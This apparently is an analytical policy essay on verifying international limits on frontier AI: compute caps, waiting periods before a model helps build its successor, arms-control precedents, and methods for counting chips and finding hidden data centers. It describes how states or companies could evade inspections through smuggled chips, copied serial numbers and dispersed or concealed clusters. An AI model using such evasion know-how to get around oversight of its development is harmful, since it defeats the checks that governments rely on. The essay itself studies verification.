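The historical average may also be too low now that AI helps with the research. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. METR's finding doesn't measure algorithmic efficiency, but if that also improved twice as fast, it would triple about every six months instead of every year, for a gain of about ninefold a year, or 729-fold over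 three years.

If the threefold estimate is right, a country that relied only on a compute cap would have to lower it by two-thirds every year to keep capabilities from rising. It would also have to monitor smaller clusters. After three years, the equivalent of the 16-chip cutoff would be less than one chip, so inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues don't think governments should do that, even if they could.

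This is the main reason the draft restricts research. The draft also lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, unless either government vetoes the change. Inspectors could examine mid-sized training runs to see whether models were improving faster than they should.

The research ban is probably the weakest part of the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, and inspectors could interview many of them. But they concede that a few people with common hardware might work on a new approach unnoticed. Inspectors would have to find even a small secret project like this, because one good idea could undo what years of counting chips had achieved.

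### Speed limits on self-improvement

Amodei's November 2026 outline for American law would limit how soon developers can use a new model to build its successor. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the wait would be 60 to 90 days, during which researchers could test the model and improve security. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the proposal. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety research.

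The rule would slow the loop in which each model helps create a better one, but it wouldn't stop AI development. Developers could still train new models, and people and older models could continue their research during the wait. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, a developer could complete the loop at most four to six times a year, even if training took no time. With a 14-day wait, the maximum would be 26 times a year.

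The rule limits how often AI can improve itself, but not how much it improves each time. If each of four rounds in a year doubled effective compute, it would grow sixteenfold, far more than the historical average. So the length of the wait matters less than what happens during it. If researchers found something dangerous in the new model, somebody would need the power to keep that model out of further research.

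Amodei's fifth principle, which he calls pacing the frontier, would provide some of that power. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the law could block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed certain thresholds and its safeguards hadn't improved to match. The block would have no fixed end date, because the developer could proceed once the safeguards caught up. Better algorithms wouldn't weaken this limit as they weaken a compute cap, since a more capable model would cross the threshold however little compute it took to train.

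An American law would bind only companies in the United States. In his September essay, Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits before governments sought an agreement with authoritarian states. The order matters because waiting alone would shrink the American lead. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every wait delayed an American company by the full 60 to 90 days and Chinese companies didn't wait, a six-month lead would last for only two or three models. The actual delays would be shorter because other research would continue, but they would add up. If China adopted the same wait, the rule would become joint restraint and the lead would shrink much less.

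Inspectors would also find it hard to tell whether a company is obeying the rule. They would need to know when training ended and what the company then used the model for. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the 14-day wait, and that the company itself decides which work counts as safety research. The second complaint is harder to answer because a tool for studying how a model reasons, for example, might also help researchers improve its reasoning. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside each company, who could at least look at such cases. But Mowshowitz notes that companies have been slow to give evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

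### Setting a threshold first

The Institute for Progress is less convinced that anyone needs to slow down. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan warn that slowing AI could delay new cures and other large benefits. They think AI companies may be able to automate their research, but are less sure how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be.

Fist and colleagues propose a version of pacing that has no effect until developers cross a threshold for risky automated AI R&D, and even then it relies on incentives to redirect research. They want any measure to have few downsides if the danger never appears, and to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. They prefer to prepare now because they fear a public backlash could otherwise lead to crude measures, such as broad bans on new data centers.

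Because the threshold is based on what AI can do in research, faster algorithmic progress would trigger the response sooner. Under the MIRI draft, the same progress would let developers build better models without exceeding the compute limit.

To apply the threshold, governments would need to know how far each company had automated its work, and most of that information is private. Fist and colleagues ask companies to publish more of it voluntarily, and they want Congress to make companies disclose how they manage the risks. They point to the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, under which developers would send the Commerce Department confidential reports on catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

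This plan also begins with American companies. Fist and colleagues would develop verification technology and keep diplomatic options open so that an international agreement is possible later. In the meantime, they would extend the American lead, which they hope would increase Washington's leverage, whereas MIRI would give up that lead.

Scher and colleagues give a good reason not to wait for a threshold. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous capability, so developers might discover that a model had one only after training it. Governments would then have to control the use of that model as well as the training of new ones, which is much more intrusive. The Institute for Progress could fairly reply that MIRI's proposal would impose enormous burdens immediately to prevent something that might not happen for years. Who is right depends mostly on how much warning there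 would be.

### Choosing between measurable and relevant limits

Compute is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but nobody can measure the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. Their legal definition of superintelligence is any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability no inspector could safely test. The draft therefore assumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

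A compute limit also restricts some harmless work. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology advisory council, made a similar complaint about a much milder American proposal. According to OhmyNews, he alleged that Anthropic was lobbying for safety rules that would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. He argued that a start-up adapting a free model of that size would have to follow all of the rules. The MIRI draft would ban developers from training such a model at all.

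A compute limit also misses some dangerous work. It doesn't cover better prompts or giving an existing model more time to think, because neither changes the model's parameters, and it doesn't cover running copies of a model to do AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for those copies to matter much. METR's finding about Anthropic suggests that they matter now, so the draft would need stronger controls on inference than originally planned.

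A direct limit on automated AI R&D would deal with this danger but be far harder to check. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to tell whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing forbidden research. Inspectors would have to look at the work itself. Capability thresholds have a related weakness, because companies know their own models best and have an interest in passing. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write rules for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game.

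Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would target the danger directly by permanently banning superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The bill's aim is clearer than that of any FLOP threshold, but a regulator would still need to decide which current training runs to stop.

Negotiators could combine the two kinds of limit. The MIRI draft does this for mid-sized training runs. The amount of compute determines which models inspectors examine, and the technical body can order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities. The two countries could do the same for larger models if they found a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP too strict. They would then have to let each other's inspectors examine their most valuable models closely, and agree on what counted as worrying.

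## When arms control has worked and when it has failed

Many arms negotiations have failed over demands to let a rival's inspectors look closely at valuable technology. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that these demands are the main reason countries seldom limit their weapons, even when an arms race leaves both sides worse off. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see can also help their own country win a war.

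### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman, who are political scientists, model two countries. One could secretly build a weapon, and the other tries to find out. The first country will keep an agreement only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where

- λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon
- τ is the chance that the other country detects work that hasn't yet succeeded
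- S is what the two countries together save by avoiding an arms race or a war
- G is what the weapon would be worth to the cheat, compared with getting caught
- k is the cost of the secret work, and δ is how much the countries value the next period relative to this one.

The left side is the reward a cheating country expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Suppose secret work costs nothing and the weapon is worth five times what the agreement saves. If each period of cheating has a 10 percent chance of success, the other country needs a 44 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 15 percent, the required chance of detection rises to 71 percent.

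Coe and Vaynman assume a country that gets its weapon will reveal it to bargain from strength. This may be wrong for AI, because a model that finds software weaknesses is more useful if the victim doesn't know about it.

Closer monitoring makes cheating less attractive, but it can also reveal so much about a country's defenses that the other country may do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. The two countries can reach a deal only if some level of monitoring is close enough to deter cheating and still safe for the country under inspection.

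If inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, the model predicts that a deal would always be possible, however much the country could gain by cheating. The other side would discover a breakout immediately and be no worse off than if it had never signed. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both stress how much a country could gain by breaking an AI agreement. In this model, a large gain requires better inspections but doesn't by itself rule out a deal. The result depends on both countries seeing the race as a burden, and Amodei, who expects great benefits from powerful AI, sees it only partly that way.

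### Which technologies are hardest to limit

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies to find which make the trade-off between verifying an agreement and protecting secrets worst. It judges each technology by its distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and its integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need more access when the two uses look alike, and the same access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

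| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian use? | Range of uses | What countries agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, from about 1970 | Yes | Narrow | Numerical limits, at first without inspections |
| Warships | Yes | Wide | Limits that spies could check |
| Nuclear materials | No | Narrow | Inspections of civilian plants |
| Biotechnology, from 1953 | No | Wide | A weapons ban without inspections |

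Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last row a "dead zone", where they also put cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and modern space technology. Arms control has failed in this zone, and the ban on biological weapons is the only real exception.

Five technologies are a small sample, and politics could explain some of the failures. Washington and Moscow tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, during some of the worst years of the late Cold War. But the talks had already stalled over dual use before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which could approach a satellite to repair or disable it, and the Americans struggled to show that the Shuttle was harmless.

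### Warships between the wars

The great powers limited battleships in the 1920s without inspections. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. The London treaty of 1930 added limits on smaller warships. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report it long before it was ready. Spies might miss a ship that was slightly too heavy, but the British Admiralty thought such violations hardly mattered.

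The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked a limit. Allied inspectors had done this successfully in Germany after the First World War, but Britain wouldn't accept inspections itself. British stocks of war material had fallen so low that officials feared France would stop believing Britain's promises of protection if it found out.

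The interwar naval treaties held down spending on large warships for over a decade before Japan left the system at the end of 1936. During that time, countries kept building other weapons. A compute cap could shift competition in the same way, toward better algorithms or more inference.

### Missiles and on-site inspections

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile numbers. The Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the time of the SALT I agreement in 1972, the Americans no longer asked for inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think it mattered more that missiles and space rockets had become easier to tell apart, because missiles had moved into underground silos while space rockets grew larger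 and stayed on open pads. If they are right, countries can sometimes make a technology easier to check by changing where and how they use it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspections because it banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, which were small and mobile enough to avoid detection by satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realized that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and sensitive factories.

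The second round succeeded because negotiators asked for less. The Americans proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor would detect any banned missiles leaving the plant but would not reveal the design of permitted ones. Both sides knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and the inspections ended ten years later.

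This is probably the most useful precedent for AI inspections. The proposal to put foreign inspectors inside AI companies with access to their records resembles the demand that failed. A tool that showed only whether a cluster was running a forbidden job would resemble the sensor, but the sensor had a much easier task because it had to recognize the shape of a missile.

The START treaties allowed inspections of long-range weapons. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. Its successor, New START, reduced the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 over Western support for Ukraine, though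 the Kremlin pledged to respect the caps, as Fortune (2026) reported. Satellites could still monitor silos and bomber bases, but they would be a poor substitute for inspectors inside a data center.

### Nuclear safeguards and the program inspectors missed

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so intelligence agencies can't judge its purpose from outside. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also wanted the Soviets to see that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, and inspectors in a nuclear plant would learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

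Iraq showed that this system could miss a weapons program. It had signed the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material it declared, but it hid the extent of a program that came very close to producing a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors uncovered the program only after Iraq lost the war. In 1997 the IAEA adopted stronger rules that let inspectors look beyond declared sites in countries that accepted them.

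The years after the war showed the opposite danger, which is suspecting cheating where there is none. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein feared that inspections of his palaces and security service would help the United States overthrow him. He had good reason, since the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and was supporting his opponents. American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Similarly, an American or Chinese AI company might keep foreign inspectors away from its best work without cheating.

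### The biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned a whole class of weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union helped create the treaty, then secretly expanded its own program, which employed tens of thousands of people and operated partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the program was mainly from a scientist who defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

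The end of the Cold War didn't solve the problem. According to the Toda Peace Institute, governments spent a decade negotiating a system of checks, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American officials objected on both sides of the trade-off, saying that the checks wouldn't catch cheats and would still put business and security secrets at risk.

### China and nuclear limits in 2026

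New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no treaty limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The French Foreign Ministry's *Expiry of the New START Treaty* (2026) holds Russia responsible because it had suspended its participation. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), criticizes Trump for turning down Putin's offer to keep the limits while they negotiated a new agreement. Washington wanted any new agreement to include China.

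China said it would not join nuclear talks "at this stage", according to AFP's *China says it will not join nuclear talks 'at this stage'* (2026). Its main stated reason is that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A foreign ministry spokesman said China's nuclear forces were "not on the same level" as theirs, as The Standard's *China says expiration of US Russia arms treaty regrettable* reported. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* cites an estimate of more than 600 Chinese warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Beijing has long said that those two countries must make deep cuts first. It also describes its arsenal as purely defensive and promises never to use nuclear weapons first, though its November 2025 policy paper explained little about why it is building so many more, according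 to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025).

China's position may have softened slightly in November. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published statement left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make cuts first. That omission alone is weak evidence of a change, and Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons.

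China accepts some transparency. It gave the United States advance notice of missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, and it has a formal notification agreement with Russia, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. It also belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit Chinese chemical plants. But it suspended nuclear talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan after only one round, held in November 2023. A similar dispute could easily disrupt AI talks.

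China's argument about unequal arsenals would be a stronger objection to some AI agreements than to others. China could use it to reject a freeze on the number of chips, which would lock in the American advantage much as a freeze on warheads would. But China would need a different reason to reject MIRI's compute cap, which would restrict the United States more than China.

### Is AI more like biology or nuclear power?

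Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI, which was not among the 24 technologies they studied, will fall in the dead zone. Inspectors may be unable to tell a military AI system from a civilian one without examining its inner workings. AI is also likely to become part of so many weapons and products that governments would refuse to show their algorithms to a rival. Vaynman and Volpe call these challenges "insurmountable" and suggest limiting how countries use AI instead of what they build, but a government could then respond only after the harm was done.

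Skeptics of joint restraint can also argue that someone can copy a trained model in minutes, just as a biologist can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a small sample. Researchers in both fields use the same skills and equipment for permitted and forbidden work, so a secret AI project could hide inside a legitimate company, as the Soviet program hid inside Biopreparat. AI may be even harder to police, because an operator can switch a cluster from serving customers to training a forbidden model almost immediately, whereas rivals had years of warning when a country built battleships.

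Supporters of restraint reply that advanced chips, unlike pathogens, cannot be grown from a sample. Very few companies can make them, and frontier training needs large data centers that are hard to disguise. AI resembles nuclear power in this respect. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on producing bomb material is easier to check than a ban on turning it into a weapon, because production is slow and happens in a few big plants, while weapon-making is quick and small in scale. By the same reasoning, governments could limit chips and large training runs and worry less about the code people write.

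They could also avoid having to tell military models from civilian ones, the problem that worries Vaynman and Volpe most. A cap on every large training run would cover both, so inspectors wouldn't need to know what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all mechanized vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies might have been able to check such a ban, but it would have deprived the civilian economy of cars and trucks. A compute cap would also be easier to check than a limit on military AI alone, but people would lose some of the benefits of civilian AI.

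Nuclear inspections are a better model for monitoring how chips are made than how they are used. A nuclear plant has few functions, so inspectors there learn little about the rest of the country. A large data center may hold the records of banks, hospitals and government agencies alongside a company's most valuable models. Inspectors would also need to distinguish a banned training run from ordinary use. Governments could reduce this problem by moving frontier training into separate buildings, much as missiles became easier to identify once they were in silos. MIRI's draft requires declared facilities, but it doesn't separate training from other work.

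Chip production may become less concentrated, especially if Chinese manufacturers catch up, and better algorithms will make each existing chip more useful to anyone who cheats. The reply to the skeptics is therefore strongest now and for very large training runs. It applies poorly to small research projects and to models that people have already copied.

### Agreement is a separate question from verification

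History gives fairly good reason to think that rivals can agree. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I and a treaty limiting missile defenses in 1972, while American forces were still fighting North Vietnam, which Moscow armed. Neither side had to be generous to sign. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) argues that the Nixon administration wanted the missile defense treaty partly for stability and partly for advantage. A hawk in Washington could support an AI agreement for similarly mixed reasons.

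Good inspection tools won't create this willingness, however. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can usefully work out how to enforce it. China's refusal to discuss nuclear limits mostly reflects a lack of willingness, since its stated objection is to the terms and would remain even if inspectors could count every warhead.

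The record on verification is harder to apply to AI. Most of the successful agreements limited large objects that took a long time to build, and none required inspectors to judge what a computer was calculating. The United States is also more open than China. Coe and Vaynman found that Washington pushed for inspections during the Cold War partly because the Soviets could already learn so much from a more open American society. China could probably learn more about American AI companies from the press and departing employees than the United States could learn about Chinese ones, so Washington would again need inspections more.

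Detection is useful only if somebody acts on it. Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that punishment follows once a country detects cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the agreement. The INF Treaty supports this argument. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019. With AI, a delay that long could be disastrous. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as MIRI assumes in its draft, then after five years a hidden cluster could do work that would have required one 243 times its size at the start.

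## Counting chips and finding hidden data centers

A hidden cluster needs chips, a building and a lot of electricity, and inspectors could look for any of these. They could count chips as they leave the factory and check that each one reaches a registered data center, or search for unregistered data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares how well these methods work as the illegal cluster gets smaller. It concludes that governments could track newly made chips even if a small number were enough to break the rules, but that small hidden sites would be very hard to find.

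Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of calculation. A newer chip may count as two or more.

### Following a chip from the factory

The count would begin with the machines that make the chips. Only ASML builds the most advanced kind, extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so inspectors could list every one and its location. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

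Inspectors at each known factory would record how many working processors it produced. Most of this work would be at TSMC, which also dominates the packaging step that joins processors to their memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten list only three producers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Inspectors could use these companies' sales to check the processor count. Suppose each AI chip takes eight stacks and a packaging plant has received eight million. If the plant reports only 900,000 finished chips, inspectors can ask where the memory for the other 100,000 went.

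Nvidia and the companies that build servers know whom they sold to. The research institute Epoch AI had used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large data centers.

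Owners would then register their chips, and inspectors would visit to count them. They wouldn't need to check every chip. If 5 percent of the chips at a site were missing or fake, a random check of 59 would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, because

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

This holds for a site of any size, but only if the operator can't fake what the inspectors see. In *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, Allen cited a news investigation into smugglers who had already sent Supermicro servers to China. When they heard that an inspection was coming, they attached copies of the serial numbers to other servers. Visits at short notice would make this harder, as would reading an identifier from the chip itself.

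Finally, inspectors would compare the totals for each country:

missing chips = made + imported − exported − destroyed − declared

A result well above zero would suggest that somebody was hiding chips. For China, imports are the least certain number in the calculation, because so many chips arrived illegally.

### How many chips China has

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

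Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. For the export-side estimate, it first added up the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Epoch AI then reduced this sum to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and increased it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of smuggled chips, but that the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Nobody knows the true share, and changing the assumption from a quarter to a tenth would make the export-side estimate two and a half times as large.

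For its estimate from the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of black-market dealers by the number of chips each might sell. It assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median was 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the estimate from the export side.

These results are reassuringly close, but both rely on some of the same cases. Epoch AI's figure for 2024 alone, 169,000 chips, is also close to an earlier estimate of about 140,000 from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2025), which gave a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer calculation from CNAS, so their agreement adds less confidence than agreement between separate methods would.

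Public records show only a small part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, and at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. Intelligence agencies see more, but they may also underestimate the total. The Tom's Hardware article *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with American investigations doubted that any organized network could supply China with over 100,000 restricted chips, but the alleged Supermicro scheme alone involved about 80,000.

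China also makes its own AI chips, and a count based on Nvidia's and TSMC's records would miss any that Chinese factories produced. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reports that China still can't make frontier AI chips at the scale or quality it wants, partly because its manufacturing equipment is weaker. The analysis that Anthropic cited puts Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026. Even that could be a lot of chips, since Huawei would make 400,000 H100-equivalents for every 10 million that Nvidia made.

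To count these chips, American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories and would have to know how many chips on each silicon wafer worked. If half of a factory's chips worked but the factory reported only 40 percent, it could divert a fifth of its usable output. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. Beijing would probably resist, since it has been building this industry to depend less on American suppliers.

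### What a 5 percent error could hide

Suppose a country holds two million H100-equivalents and the inspectors' count could be wrong by 5 percent. Up to 100,000 could be missing without anyone being able to prove it. By the earlier calculation, these could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, or the 10²⁷ FLOP of today's frontier models in a little over nine months.

China probably has close to two million H100-equivalents, but the margin of error in outside estimates is far larger than 5 percent. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million by the end of 2025. Adding Epoch's low and high estimates of smuggling gives a total between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. If China declared 1.5 million, American officials couldn't tell from these estimates whether the declaration was complete or left out as many as 1.3 million.

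Governments that cooperated could do much better, because they could compel companies to hand over confidential records. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, both countries begin by locating the chips that already exist. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the project's researchers estimate the two countries could find 98.5 percent of them. Most of the chips are in enormous data centers, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to many of the others.

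The remaining 1.5 percent would be 30,000 chips in a country with two million, or about 300,000 of the 20.2 million worldwide. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that each government would still have to trust the other's initial declaration, and that many of the systems the plan relies on don't exist yet. The first objection is especially strong for China, because a customer record is much less useful when the customer was a front company.

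### What a data center looks like from outside

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat is the best clue for spotting a data center from above. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of the three smaller sites. The training times assume the same chip speed as before.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
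|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers unusually large for the building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large halls, usually with substations and generators | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

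The site with 10,000 chips might cover only 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building would look odd. Satellites can reliably detect sites of about this size or larger, but the evidence for that limit is thin. It comes from a single test of a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every site above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

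These limits make a low compute cap much harder to police than a high one. Someone with a single container of chips could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, and satellites would not detect it. Breaking a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would require a site about as large as the biggest in the table.

Studying a known data center is also much easier than discovering one. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, identifies the substations, gas turbines and cooling equipment at Colossus, a Memphis data center owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimated from the cooling equipment that the site used between 200 and 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. With an error that large, many thousands of chips could go undetected even in a known data center.

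FAS considers satellite images a poor way to find data centers from scratch but a good way to follow their construction. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. Images from that month showed that builders hadn't finished the foundations. Data centers usually take 18 to 30 months to build, so analysts would have many chances to notice a new one. They would have a harder time if a government put the chips in an existing factory.

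Utility records could help find hidden data centers, because a data center uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. That is an average of 75 MW each, enough to power about 75,000 H100-equivalents. The records also come from utilities in the country under suspicion, and a cheating government could alter them. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but they need permission to fly overhead.

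More efficient chips will make all of these methods less useful. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google data center in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 MW, and projects that it will have 904,000 and use 395 MW by late 2028. A 10 MW site could hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents with today's mix of chips and about 23,000 with the later mix.

People may reveal sites that satellites miss. Scher and colleagues would combine spying with protection for whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, so the suppliers of those parts could help inspectors find the data centers. They also warn that underwater data centers and other hidden sites with very good security would be hard to find with these methods. Smaller sites have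 fewer employees and suppliers who might report them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders couldn't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government tried hard to conceal it, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

### Large and small hidden projects

Supporters of restraint argue that large projects are hard to hide, and that the chipmaker audits proposed in AI Frontiers would give both countries a reliable count of chips. This argument is strong for new chips but weaker for chips already in China, projects spread across many sites, and projects that need very few chips. How strong each objection is depends on whether the secret project has, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents or only 1,000.

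Existing stockpiles are the best source of chips for a large project. The uncertainty in the number of smuggled chips alone is more than ten times the number the project would need, and even perfect monitoring of new chips wouldn't find any existing ones. But the project would still need about 100 MW and a lot of cooling, so a single site would probably attract attention. The project would also have trouble replacing broken chips. Counting wouldn't detect the small project, because its one thousand chips are only 0.05 percent of two million, and nobody proposes a count that accurate.

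A large project could avoid detection by satellite by spreading its chips across many sites. This is difficult because chips training one model must repeatedly combine their results, and links between cities are much slower than links inside a building. Researchers are working on methods that combine results less often. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that a site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW. It cites an estimate of about 500 existing data centers with more than 10 MW of capacity. Any of these could hold 5,000 H100s, and twenty could hold 100,000.

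It is unclear how well a frontier model could be trained across separate sites. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a data center company's blog post, describes a Chinese network that links sites across 2,000 kilometers. It repeats a claim from Chinese media that the combined sites are 98 percent as efficient as a single data center, but it doesn't show that anyone has trained a frontier model this way. Running many copies of an existing model for AI research would be much easier to spread out, because each copy can mostly work alone.

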